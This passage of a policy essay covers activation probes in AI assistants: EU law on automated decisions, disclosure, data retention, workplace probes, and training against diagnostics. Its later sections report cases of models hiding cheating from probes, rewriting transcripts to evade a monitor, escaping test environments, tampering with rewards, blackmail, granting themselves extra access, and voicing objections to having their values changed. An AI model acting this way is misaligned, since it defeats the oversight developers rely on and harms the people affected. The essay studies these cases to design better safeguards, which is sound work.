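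The EU Court of Justice went further in Case C-634/21, decided in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a poor score for a woman who was then refused a loan. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA gave her only general information and said that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, people might be unable to find out how they were scored, because the agency would not have to tell them and the bank would not know.

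Operators and developers could leave users in the same gap. If a developer passes a flag to an operator, and the operator closes the customer's account almost every time, the developer's flag may count as the decision. The developer would then need one of the exceptions and would owe the customer the safeguards. It is less certain that the same reasoning applies within a single company where a reviewer nearly always follows the probe, because SCHUFA involved two companies. But the Court wanted to stop companies from avoiding Article 22 by splitting up a decision, and a single company could also do that. A developer can protect itself by recording how often reviewers overturn flags, since a rate near zero suggests either that the probe is extremely accurate or that reviewers aren't really checking its flags.

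In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court held that a person affected by an automated decision can demand an intelligible explanation of how the company used their data to reach it, and that a formula alone isn't enough. If the company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the person's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. A company that feared an explanation would help attackers could make a similar case, but it couldn't refuse outright.

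The Digital Omnibus proposal would also soften Article 22 by allowing automated decisions that a contract requires, even if a human could have made them. The rights to human intervention and to contest the decision would remain.

### Does the Digital Services Act require reasons?

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, is more specific. Article 17 requires a hosting service to give a clear statement of reasons to anyone it restricts because of information they provided, including by suspending their account or all or part of the service. The statement must identify the facts and the rule behind the decision, explain how to challenge it, and disclose whether the company used automated means to find the material. If a probe flagged a conversation, the company would have to tell the user that software had flagged it, but probably not what the score was.

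It is unclear whether an AI assistant is a hosting service, which the law defines as one that stores information provided by its users at their request. Assistants store uploaded files and chat histories, but they mainly write new text, so a provider could argue that the storage is incidental. The case for calling them hosting services is stronger for features that let people publish their own chatbots or share conversations with the public. Article 17 covers only hosting services, so it does not apply if the assistant counts only as a search engine.

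Even if the duty applies, it fits some responses better than others. Suspending an account because of a user's prompts is close to what the law describes. Declining to write one reply is further from that description, since the company hasn't removed or hidden anything the user stored. Switching the user to a weaker model might count as suspending part of the service, but that reading is untested.

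The right to complain is narrower still. Article 20 requires an internal complaints system in which qualified staff supervise decisions and don't leave them to software alone. It exempts most small companies and applies to online platforms, which spread users' information to the public, so it would not normally cover a private conversation with an assistant.

If an assistant counts as a hosting service, Article 18 would also require its provider to inform the authorities promptly on becoming aware of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. A score alone would be weak grounds for that suspicion, but a reviewer who had read the conversation might well have enough.

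## What should users and businesses be told, and what should they be able to refuse?

Most people whose requests pass through a probe never trigger a flag, so a right to be notified and to appeal after a flag doesn't help them. They will know about the probe only if the company tells everybody in advance. A company could disclose that it reads activations at all, which properties it looks for, how often the probe is wrong, and what the probe reported about a particular conversation. These disclosures help different people and carry different risks.

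### What could a company disclose?

Someone deciding whether to paste a medical letter into a chatbot may want to know that software will score it. Telling people that a probe exists does little to weaken security, because an attacker still can't see the activations or the probe's weights. Anthropic had already described its probes publicly when it invited people to attack a similar system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that only two of about 100,000 attempts succeeded, each on a single fairly simple task. Testers at AISI got answers to one-off hacking questions within hours, but nothing suggests that knowing about the probe helped them.

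A notice could discourage people from asking innocent but embarrassing questions, especially if "reading internal states" sounds like mind-reading. Careful wording would help, such as "Software scores each request for signs of cyberattacks and weapons, using the model's internal calculations. A high score leads to a second check."

That notice also names the properties being probed for, as it should, because users can't judge how intrusive a probe is without knowing what it detects. Attackers could use such a list to find unmonitored subjects, but they can discover the broad subjects anyway by getting blocked, and the company can keep the training examples and exact boundaries private. A list like Anthropic's four subjects for Fable 5 reassures people only if it is complete, because a company can easily add another probe.

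Publishing error rates lets outsiders check whether a company has set its thresholds sensibly. A detailed account of which attacks get through would help attackers, but false positive rates would help them much less. Yet companies tend to publish more precise figures on successful attacks than on false positives. Anthropic reports that an automated attacker completed 5% of its test tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with that model's usual safeguards. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch to a weaker model, but readers can't tell how many of the switches that did occur were false positives.

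The result for a particular conversation is the most useful information to disclose to the person concerned, but also the riskiest to give out freely, because attackers can use live scores to improve their prompts. Delaying disclosure reduces this risk. Under the GDPR, people can request a copy of their personal data, and a company normally has a month to reply. A month's wait is too long for an attacker to adjust a prompt word by word, but they could send 500 versions and request all the scores together. Leaving out the exact scores, for example by only notifying people that a conversation was flagged, would make this less useful to attackers.

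Who receives the result also matters. A user who learns of a flag can correct it, but if an employer or operator learns of it first, the user may have to explain a conversation they thought was private.

### What do Anthropic, OpenAI and Google tell people now?

Anthropic is the most explicit. Its system card for Fable 5 says that a probe reads Claude's internal activations, "screening all traffic". Its documents for ordinary customers are vaguer. The *Usage Policy* says that Anthropic's Safeguards Team "implements detection and monitoring", a phrase that could cover many methods. *Updates to our Privacy Policy* summarises changes that took effect on July 8, 2026, a month after Fable 5's launch. The summary covers connected apps, identity checks and research studies, but not activations.

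A system card isn't enough by itself. Anthropic disclosed its hidden limits on AI research in the same system card. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes the passage as one paragraph buried in 319 pages. Specialists found it within hours and objected loudly, even though Anthropic expected the limits to affect only about 0.03% of traffic. An ordinary user would never have seen it. The basic facts should be in the product and the privacy policy, and the system card should give the details for those who want them.

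OpenAI's customers can't tell whether the company runs probes on their conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI described classifiers that assess "text, image, and audio content" in real time. Its data page for developers lists classifier outputs among the information it derives from customers' content, but doesn't explain what the classifiers take as input. The probes that OpenAI has publicly described are for monitoring its own internal work.

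Google's plainest statement about probes in Gemini is a sentence in a research paper by Kramár and colleagues. In 2025, Google's notice to developers about abuse of the Gemini API said that the company kept prompts and replies for 55 days and checked them automatically and manually. The notice didn't mention activations, so a Gemini user would have to read a research paper to learn about the probes.

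This vagueness may be lawful. The GDPR requires a company to explain its purposes, such as "detecting misuse", but doesn't clearly require it to name the technique for every automated check. A company that wants people to trust the technique still has good reason to name it.

### What can an operator control?

A business building on a closed model has less control than its customers probably assume. When a business uses Fable 5 through the API, Anthropic by default blocks a flagged request and returns a reason with a category. The business can arrange for a weaker model to answer instead.

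In the hospital example, the software firm would therefore learn that a cybersecurity safeguard had blocked the administrator's request. The administrator would see only what the firm's product displayed, perhaps "Something went wrong". Anthropic doesn't let the firm turn the safeguard off, with good reason, since an attacker could sign up as an operator to do the same.

Developers have much less reason to keep operators uninformed. A developer could give each operator the number of flags in its traffic by category, test results on similar traffic, and warning before it adds a property or retrains a probe. Anthropic's August biology update reduced the number of switches, but a retraining that increased it could break a firm's product overnight without the firm knowing why. In return, operators should tell the person whose request was blocked which category it was flagged under.

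Operators need this information partly because developers hold them responsible for their users' conduct. OpenAI requires customers on its stricter privacy terms to make sure their users follow its policies. The hospital's software firm would struggle to do that without knowing which requests caused problems.

### Does "zero data retention" cover the readings?

Banks, hospitals and law firms often buy AI services on terms called zero data retention, under which the developer doesn't store prompts or replies after processing them. These terms mainly cover the text, not everything calculated from it. Anthropic said in a June 2026 help page that it still keeps the results of its safety classifiers under these agreements. OpenAI's terms exclude "customer content" from its monitoring logs, but not information derived from that content, such as classifier outputs.

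Neither company mentions probes here, but a probe's score is a classifier result in any ordinary sense. Suppose a law firm defending someone accused of hacking uses an assistant to analyse the evidence. The developer deletes the text but keeps the twenty "cyberattack" flags that one team at the firm triggered in a week. Anyone who sees the flags can guess what kind of case the team is working on. A firm that needs confidentiality should ask how long the developer keeps scores as well as text.

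A probe that examines one request at a time doesn't need stored text, but the 2026 dispute over retention was about patterns across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work.

From June 9, Anthropic kept Fable 5 and Mythos 5 prompts and replies for 30 days, even for customers who had zero retention on other models. Its staff couldn't read them by default, but a small group of approved reviewers could open flagged material, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each access. Businesses could refuse only by staying on older models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps its test questions secret, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an August report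 in which Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, "especially if competitors do not follow".

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, which keeps the text on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that OpenAI's staff don't have. Automated systems look for patterns and send OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. The customer sees the full alert and can share the text with OpenAI to appeal.

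Two weeks later, Anthropic backed away from its rule after businesses objected, as Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar design, in which the customer can store the text in its own cloud account and flags go to the customer's staff. Neither company's announcement mentions activations.

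The 30-day rule remains the default for Fable 5 and its successors. Anthropic's *Covered Models* offers eligible customers zero retention for their own internal applications until the new system is ready, and reserves the right to withdraw it. OpenAI can also move particular customers to stricter terms after written notice. The main arrangements now look like this:

| Arrangement | Who holds the text | What the developer's staff can see |
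|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for Fable 5 and later | Anthropic or the cloud provider, for at least 30 days | Flagged text, through a logged process |
| Anthropic's temporary zero retention | Nobody, after processing | Classifier results |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with every option on | The customer | No text, since the customer reviews the flags |
| OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | Category and severity of alerts |
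| OpenAI's Private Retention | OpenAI, encrypted | No text, unless the law requires review |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention, for severe risks | OpenAI, for flagged material | Flagged text |

OpenAI makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which it keeps for manual review even under its zero-retention terms.

Stored scores could sometimes replace stored text. If one account sends 300 prompts in an hour and they all score just below the threshold, the scores alone suggest that someone is testing the limits. But scores would probably miss an example that OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave reporters, in which somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Each question might score low, and connecting them would require the text.

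Under Anthropic's arrangements, a business can negotiate over who stores the text and who reads the flags, but not over the live classifiers, which monitor all traffic. Consumers can't negotiate over storage or review. OpenAI's new system doesn't cover its consumer ChatGPT plans, and Anthropic already stored consumers' conversations. Anthropic designed its system with more than 100 large customers, including the biggest US banks. Ordinary users had no comparable say, which is one reason not to leave disclosure entirely to contracts.

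Employees may lose privacy when their company gains it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer must now find staff to handle the alerts. An employee's flagged conversation may therefore go to a colleague in the security department instead of a stranger at Anthropic. Companies should tell staff about this and not use the alerts for performance reviews.

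### Can an employer read stress or loyalty?

An operator that runs an open-weight model can install its own probes for any target it chooses. Suppose an insurance company runs such a model on its own servers as a writing assistant for 400 claims handlers. It adds one probe for stress and another for loyalty, meant to identify staff who are about to resign. Anthropic's usage policy restricts its customers' use of Claude for surveillance and profiling, but no developer monitors what the insurer does with a model on its own machines.

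The stress probe is flawed because it can pick up customers' distress as well as the handler's. Claims handlers spend their days pasting in letters from angry and frightened customers, and the model processes the emotions in those letters along with the handler's own words. The probe may mostly identify the handlers with the worst caseloads, which the insurer can already see from its caseload figures.

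Suppose that 20 of the 400 staff plan to leave, and that the loyalty probe catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It flags 12 people correctly and 38 wrongly, so about three quarters of the flagged staff had no plans to leave. If managers stop offering them training or promotion, they may decide to leave.

Staff representatives could at least inspect the set-up. Undercurrent uses a settings file to specify which activations go to which probe, and Khatri wanted the file to be "a reviewable artefact" separate from the program code. But the file identifies each probe only by a name, such as "wellbeing", and a probe with that name may measure something else. The representatives would also need to see which examples the probe was trained on and who receives its scores.

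Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the ban covers emotions inferred from a face, a voice or a way of typing, but not from written text. Article 5 doesn't mention biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, but the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system does, and the guidelines follow that definition.

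The insurer's stress probe is probably outside the ban if staff type their requests, or if a separate program turns their speech into text before it reaches the model. If the model processes the sound itself, the activations can carry the speaker's tone of voice, and the ban probably applies. Concern for staff wellbeing wouldn't exempt the voice version, because the guidelines don't count general stress monitoring as a safety measure. The guidelines don't bind the courts, though, which could read the article more broadly. The ban is a poor fit for the loyalty probe whether staff type or speak, because planning to resign isn't an emotion.

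The distinction makes little sense for the claims handler, whose manager gets the same guess either way. A broader ban is possible under EU law. The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to implement by December 2, 2026, forbids digital labour platforms from using automated systems to process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, whatever the source. It also forbids them from using personal data to predict whether workers will exercise rights such as joining a union. The directive covers couriers and drivers who work through apps, but not the insurer's staff.

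The insurer would still face other obstacles in Europe. Stress scores may count as health data, which is specially protected, and a loyalty probe that picked up union sympathies would also produce protected data. Explicit consent is an exception, but European data protection authorities doubt that employees can freely consent to monitoring by an employer who could dismiss them. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of an engineer whose employer had read his private messages. It told national courts to consider whether a worker had advance notice, how far the monitoring went, and whether something less intrusive would have worked. In Germany, employers with a works council generally need its agreement before introducing technology that can monitor staff behaviour.

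American workers have less protection. New York requires employers to give written notice of electronic monitoring, but they can still monitor. The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using lie detectors, including "psychological stress evaluators" and similar devices for judging honesty. A lawyer could argue that the law covers a probe used to identify dishonest or disloyal staff, but the argument is untested.

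The insurer should run neither probe, even where the law allows it. The readings would be poor, staff couldn't safely refuse, and people who knew about the probes would stop asking the assistant for help with difficult letters. The insurer would learn more about stress from an anonymous survey.

### When should a user be able to refuse?

Consent fails at work because employees can't safely withhold it. A cyberattack probe can't depend on consent either, since attackers would certainly refuse. In the earlier example, the probe caught about 91 of 100 harmful exchanges and wrongly flagged about 70,000 harmless ones. Suppose users could opt out, and those who did had been sending 90% of the harmful exchanges and 5% of the harmless ones. The probe would then catch only about nine harmful exchanges and still wrongly flag about 66,500 harmless ones, so honest users would face nearly as many false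 flags for a tenth of the protection.

Companies therefore look for another legal basis. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* gave the company's "legitimate interests" as its legal basis for detecting misuse. Under the GDPR, this basis requires weighing the company's reasons against the person's rights. People may object, but a company with compelling reasons can continue.

The duty to protect others has limits too. In *Tarasoff* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that therapists whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The ruling put safety above confidentiality, but only where the therapist had recognised the danger or should have. It doesn't require therapists to search every patient's diary. A company that screens all its users goes much further. Doing so without consent is justified only to prevent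 much more serious harms, such as mass-casualty weapons or attacks on hospitals.

Whether refusal is reasonable depends mostly on whom the monitoring protects.

| Monitoring | Whom it mainly protects | Should the user be able to refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Probes for weapons and cyberattacks | People outside the conversation | No, because attackers would refuse first |
| Probes for the model's own deception or recklessness | Users and everyone else | No, but the company shouldn't store the readings as facts about the user |
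| A suicide probe that triggers a helpline notice | The user | Yes, at least for adults |
| Storing text to find patterns across requests | People outside the conversation | Not entirely, but a business should be able to hold the text itself |
| Research on users' inferred traits | The company and future users | Yes, and it should be off until the user agrees |
| An employer's stress or loyalty probe | The employer | Yes, but refusal isn't enough protection, so the employer shouldn't run it |

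The suicide probe is the hardest of these to let users refuse, because the people who switch it off may be the ones who need it. But with the probe off, the model still reads what they write and can offer a helpline number. Switching it off only prevents a separate score about their mental health, and someone who fears that score may not mention suicide at all if they can't refuse it.

A refusal also has to hold when a conversation is flagged by mistake. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause in Anthropic's privacy policy that lets users opt out of having their conversations used for training. The opt-out doesn't apply to conversations flagged for safety review, which Anthropic may use to improve its detection of harmful content, enforce its policies or "advance AI safety research". Using a false alarm to correct the classifier that raised it is easy to defend,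 but safety research is a much broader purpose. A novelist who opted out shouldn't lose that choice because a probe wrongly flagged a chapter as a threat.

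## May developers train or adjust a model on what its diagnostics show?

A developer can use a false alarm to correct a classifier without changing the model. Often, though, the developer wants to change the model instead. If a probe shows that a model cheats on programming tasks, the developer might train the model until the flags stop. They could stop because the model no longer cheats, or because it still cheats but its activations no longer match what the probe learned to detect.

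Suppose a developer runs a model on 10,000 programming tasks and it cheats on 500 of them. A probe flags 90% of the cheating runs and 1% of the honest ones. The developer then trains the model to avoid flags, which could have two results.

| | Before training | Cheating removed | Cheating hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with cheating | 500 | 51 | 500 |
| Share of cheating the probe catches | 90% | 90% | 10% |
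| Cheating runs flagged | 450 | 46 | 50 |
| Honest runs wrongly flagged | 95 | 99 | 95 |
| Total flags | 545 | 145 | 145 |
| Cheating runs missed | 50 | 5 | 450 |

Flags fall from 545 to 145 in both the middle and last columns. In the last column, though, the model cheats as often as before, and the probe misses nine times as many cases. The developer can't distinguish the two results by flag count, but could by checking 1,000 random runs by hand. That check would find about 5 cases of cheating in the middle column and about 50 in the last.

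Training can favour hidden cheating without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores the most points. Suppose an attempt gains 1 point for passing a task's tests and loses 1 point if a probe of the model's internal states flags it as cheating. Cheating always passes, while honest work passes 30% of the time. If the probe wrongly flags 1% of honest attempts, they average 0.29 points. Cheating averages 0.1 points if the probe catches 90% of it, but 0.9 if the probe catches only 10%. The penalty therefore makes honest work score higher than cheating the probe usually catches, but training still favours cheating it usually misses.

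Whether training favors honest work depends as much on the task as on the probe. If honest work passed 95% of the time, it would earn 0.94, more than even hidden cheating. If the task could not be done honestly, only cheating would earn anything.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of how much feedback helps a model evade a text monitor. The company took records of cheating that the monitor reliably caught and had the model rewrite them to look less suspicious. With one attempt at each, none dropped below the threshold for a severe problem. When the model could make up to 50 edits and see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% did. Anthropic considers the second set-up unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train against this monitor, but that reason would no longer apply if it started to.

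### The norm on written reasoning

Developers first faced this problem with chains of thought. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, compare written reasoning to activations. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a model only for its final answer, so its reasoning may contain things that training would punish in the answer, such as "Let's hack". Once a developer also scores the reasoning, training rewards the model for making the reasoning look good too.

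The resulting norm is that developers shouldn't reward or penalise a model for what it writes in its chain of thought. It goes back largely to a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI. Korbak and colleagues cite that study as evidence that monitors catch more misbehaviour when they can read the reasoning. They also cite its warning that supervising the reasoning may make it a less faithful record of how a model reached its decision. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (May 2026) gives the company's reason for the norm, which is that rewarding well-behaved reasoning could teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts while it continues to misbehave.

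Korbak and colleagues allow for exceptions to the norm. They think a developer might reasonably score the reasoning if doing so greatly improved a model's behaviour and made the model only slightly harder to monitor. They make no recommendation on whether to show users the reasoning. Users could report problems they saw in it, but companies might then feel pressure to train it to look safe.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have broken the norm by accident. In about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error gave the software that calculates rewards access to the model's chain of thought. These episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a few science and mathematics tasks. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*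 counts this as at least the second independent incident at Anthropic, and argues that such a failure would be far more dangerous with a more powerful model.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) traces the accidental training to several misconfigurations. The company had been producing training environments, meaning tasks with their scoring rules, faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month, rebuilt the software and added technical safeguards against accidentally training on reasoning. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for various problems and reinstated them only after repairs.

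OpenAI used a new automated system to find its own accidents. They affected GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini models, but not GPT-5.5. The company found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Anthropic is also unsure what its error did, but thinks it may have affected Mythos Preview's ability to reason without showing it or to keep secrets. In one test, a model has to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. The success rate in runs with long written reasoning rose from about 0% for earlier models to 3.8% for Mythos Preview, but no evidence links that rise to the error.

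A monitor can also influence what a model learns when nobody scores the model's reasoning. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests in 2026, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and ends the task. It also made a version for use in training, with changes meant to avoid rewarding the model for getting past the classifier. Without such changes, the model could earn points only for escape attempts that the classifier missed. Discarding the flagged runs wouldn't fully solve this, because training would still reinforce the missed attempts.

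### Should the norm cover activations too?

Anthropic's April 2026 assessment states that the company doesn't train against monitoring based on chains of thought or activations, with two exceptions. One was a technical error, and the other was that filters with access to the reasoning had screened some training data taken from earlier models. Anthropic's rule is one of the few published ones that explicitly cover internal diagnostics.

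The argument for keeping diagnostics out of training is that they may be a developer's last independent check on a model. A developer that trains on a model's answers can still examine its reasoning, and one that trains on the reasoning can still examine the activations. If it also trains on the activations and the warning signs disappear, it may have nothing left to examine. In *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Dubach similarly worries that rewarding a model for innocent-looking descriptions from a natural language autoencoder could encourage it to satisfy the reader.

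Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind defends research on training with model internals in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. All training pushes a model towards some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason why developers may train on behaviour but not on internals. Internals may also make some goals easier to specify, such as getting a model to behave well for the right reasons rather than just because it has recognised a test. Nanda adds that interpretability hasn't yet proved itself as a final check, and that training that breaks one interpretability tool may leave others working.

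Critics who replied to the post were less worried about the research than about what companies would do with it. One expected companies to assume a useful technique was harmless until somebody proved otherwise. Nanda thought the engineering would be too much trouble for leading models any time soon, but another commenter estimated it would take a few days at most.

Nanda is right that experiments have to settle much of this. But developers now have more to lose than the post suggests, because OpenAI uses probes to monitor its own agents and Anthropic runs monitors based on translated activations. Developers can test these methods on research models without risking the diagnostics they rely on for their main models.

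### Training directly against a probe

A developer can train a model against a probe in two ways. It can include the probe's score in the quantity that training minimises, so that the changes to the model that would lower the score can be calculated directly. Or it can subtract the score from the reward, so that the model receives only a total and what raises it must be found by trial and error. Nanda considers the second less worrying, but a commenter expected it to be worse because it might teach the model to avoid many probes instead of one.

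Nanda is more concerned about retraining the probe repeatedly, for example every 100 steps. If a model learns to evade a fixed probe, the developer can probably train a new one afterwards. But if the developer uses every new probe in training, the model is under constant pressure to become unreadable to probes in general.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, by its co-founder Thomas McGrath, accepts that naively training a model against a probe teaches the model to fool the probe. Goodfire had more success using a probe to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. The probe supplied the reward, but it read the activations of a frozen copy of the model instead of the model in training. The trained model therefore couldn't increase its reward just by rearranging its activations and had to change what it wrote. The method kept working over billions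 of tokens of training. Surprisingly, the probe could still detect hallucinations from the trained model's activations too.

This is encouraging evidence against a total ban on research. But hallucinations are an easy case because someone can check the text for them, whereas a hidden motive might never appear in the text. If the frozen copy also reads the chain of thought, the model can improve its score by writing different reasoning, so the developer is again training on reasoning.

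Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for being readable rather than for looking innocent. The model attempts each question several times, and the reasoning in each attempt gets a higher reward the more it helps predict the answer that followed. If an answer has a probability of 80% after its own reasoning but 20% on average across the reasoning from all the attempts, the reward is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, before an adjustment for length. Vague reasoning that could have come before any answer gets a reward of about 0.

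This training uses no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to evade. The researchers applied the method to a version of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, that they had trained to reason more briefly. On one set of science questions, the method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On unmodified models, it also helped activation probes predict unsafe behaviour. A literal ban on shaping the chain of thought would rule this method out. However, Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its reasoning.

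### Repairing the data or the task

A developer can also use a diagnostic to find the cause of a fault, then fix that cause without rewarding the model for a low score on the diagnostic. Anthropic took the first of these steps when it used an autoencoder to find the training data behind Claude's replies in the wrong language. Goodfire proposes addressing reward hacking by using probes to identify broken environments and impossible tasks, so that developers can repair them before further training.

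In the earlier example, hidden cheating earned 0.9 points because it still passed the tests. If the developer closes the loophole, cheating earns nothing even when the probe misses it. Anthropic has found that environments that allow or require cheating contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour. To study the effect, it trained a model on 80 environments open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's public models didn't misbehave to the same degree in the same cybersecurity simulations.

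Developers need to know what causes a behaviour to repair it well. When Claude refused too many requests for help with AI safety research, Anthropic found that certain stylistic features were triggering the refusals. It corrected an imbalance in its training data without training on any safety research requests. Anthropic's repairs for blackmail by AI agents took several months. After early internal use of Mythos Preview revealed problems such as the model giving itself extra access, the company added tasks that rewarded the model only for avoiding the behaviour, not for finishing the job, so a more covert version would earn no reward.

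Repairs can still make a diagnostic less effective over time. If 100 training environments teach cheating and a monitor exposes 90 of them, then after those 90 are repaired, the model can learn to cheat only from the 10 that the monitor can't detect. Korbak and colleagues describe this as a possible evolutionary pressure across training runs. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) similarly warns that a developer is likely to manage what it knows it will measure. Repair is still the best of these responses, but the developer should also look for faults in ways that don't depend on the same monitor.

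### Choosing between checkpoints

A developer with 20 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training, could release the one with the lowest flag rate. This choice applies much weaker pressure than training on the score, because picking one of 20 conveys only as much information as four or five yes-or-no answers, while reinforcement learning can use the score in every episode.

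Choosing the checkpoint with the fewest flags can still go wrong. Suppose two checkpoints each cheat on 5% of tasks, but the probe catches 90% of the cheating in the first and 50% in the second. With a false positive rate of 1%, it flags 5.45% of runs from the first and 3.45% from the second. The developer would choose the second, although it cheats just as often and the probe misses more of its cheating.

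A better approach is to test the diagnostic on each checkpoint, using cases where the right answer is known, and to prefer checkpoints where it still works. Korbak and colleagues similarly suggest that, for written reasoning, developers might go back to an earlier checkpoint if monitorability declines during training.

Developers can also remove a fault by returning to an earlier checkpoint. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began addressing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. The company changed the training environments and resumed from a checkpoint that predated the behaviour. Without those changes, training could have reproduced the fault.

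### Steering a model while it works

Steering adds a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations as it runs, to push the model towards or away from a concept. It requires no further training, and the developer can switch it off. The probes that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Rakuten have described read activations but don't change them. The evidence on steering comes mainly from tests.

*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, reports that steering the model towards positive emotions made it take more destructive actions, and steering it towards negative ones made it take fewer. A company trying to make its assistant more cheerful could therefore have made it more dangerous.

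Steering can also make a probe misleading. The toy probe with weights (2, −1, 0.5) gives 3.5 for the activation (1.5, 0, 1). Adding (−0.5, 0.2, 0) changes the activation to (1, 0.2, 1), which lowers the result to 2.3. The result falls because the developer changed the probe's input, whether or not the model behaves better. The developer therefore has to judge steering by the model's behaviour, and run its safety tests on the steered version if customers will use that version.

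Users should also know about such adjustments. If a developer steered its model towards caution whenever a request looked like a cyberattack, the hospital administrator might get a script that missed some of the vulnerable machines, with no sign that anything had changed. After a refusal, the administrator would at least know to look elsewhere. Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5 drew the same objection.

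Some people also worry about what training and steering might do to the model itself. Anthropic included emotion probes in its welfare assessment of Mythos Preview. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that the model rated its condition as mildly negative in 43.2% of automated interviews. Its recurring concerns included not being involved in its own training and that someone might change its values without its consent. In longer interviews, it also raised concerns about having psychological traits directly imposed on it. Training shaped these answers too, so they are weak evidence of real experience. But if models can suffer, training one to lower its readings on a distress probe could remove the sign of suffering without relieving it.

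### Keeping some diagnostics out of training

Anthropic's oversight includes what it calls an outer layer, made up of monitoring during training, audits and monitoring after release. When this layer reveals a fault, staff build a small, fixed test that recreates it. They try out repairs on that test and take the training data from a source separate from both the test and the outer layer. Staff don't use the outer layer to develop the repair, so it can still provide an independent check afterwards.

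Goodfire suggests using one set of tools for training and another for testing. Training needs tools that use little compute and can run constantly, while a final audit can use slower, more thorough ones. McGrath acknowledges that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, which limits how independent the two sets can be. Reserving a second linear probe of the same property for testing would therefore add little protection. A tool that works differently or a direct check of what the model did would add more.

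A held-back diagnostic also becomes less reliable each time a developer uses it to decide whether a repair worked. Suppose it wrongly clears a faulty model 10% of the time and its errors are independent. A developer who tries up to ten ineffective repairs, stopping as soon as the diagnostic clears the model, has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of releasing a faulty model. Developers should record every use of a held-back diagnostic and keep another in reserve.

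A diagnostic can stop working even if developers hold it back from training. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a deception probe that failed after reinforcement learning, even though the training never used the probe. One explanation is that the probe never measured truth. If the instructions call for the correct answer in every example used to train a probe, it can't learn to distinguish correct answers from instructed ones, and it goes wrong when the instructions call for a false answer. Probes trained on both truthful and deceptive examples separated true from false perfectly at the model's final layer, where probes trained only on truthful examples scored near zero. Developers should therefore retest held-back diagnostics on known cases, including cases of deliberate deception, after each major round of training.

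The case for a firm ban on training with probes is strongest for those that look for deception or hidden aims, because if one stops working, the developer may have no other way to find out what it has missed. If a developer uses a probe to teach a model a tidier coding style and the probe stops working, anyone can still check the style by reading the code. Nanda has few worries about uses like that, but thinks that training against reward hacking might damage the ability to detect deception in general.

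## Which laws and review practices cover these tools?

Retesting a diagnostic after every major round of training takes time and can delay a release, so developers have a reason to skip it. No law in force in December 2026 clearly requires them to retest. The closest statutes deal with catastrophic risks or with AI products in general, and none mentions activations or probes. They can still apply, because a duty to log events or reduce risks covers whatever technique a company uses.

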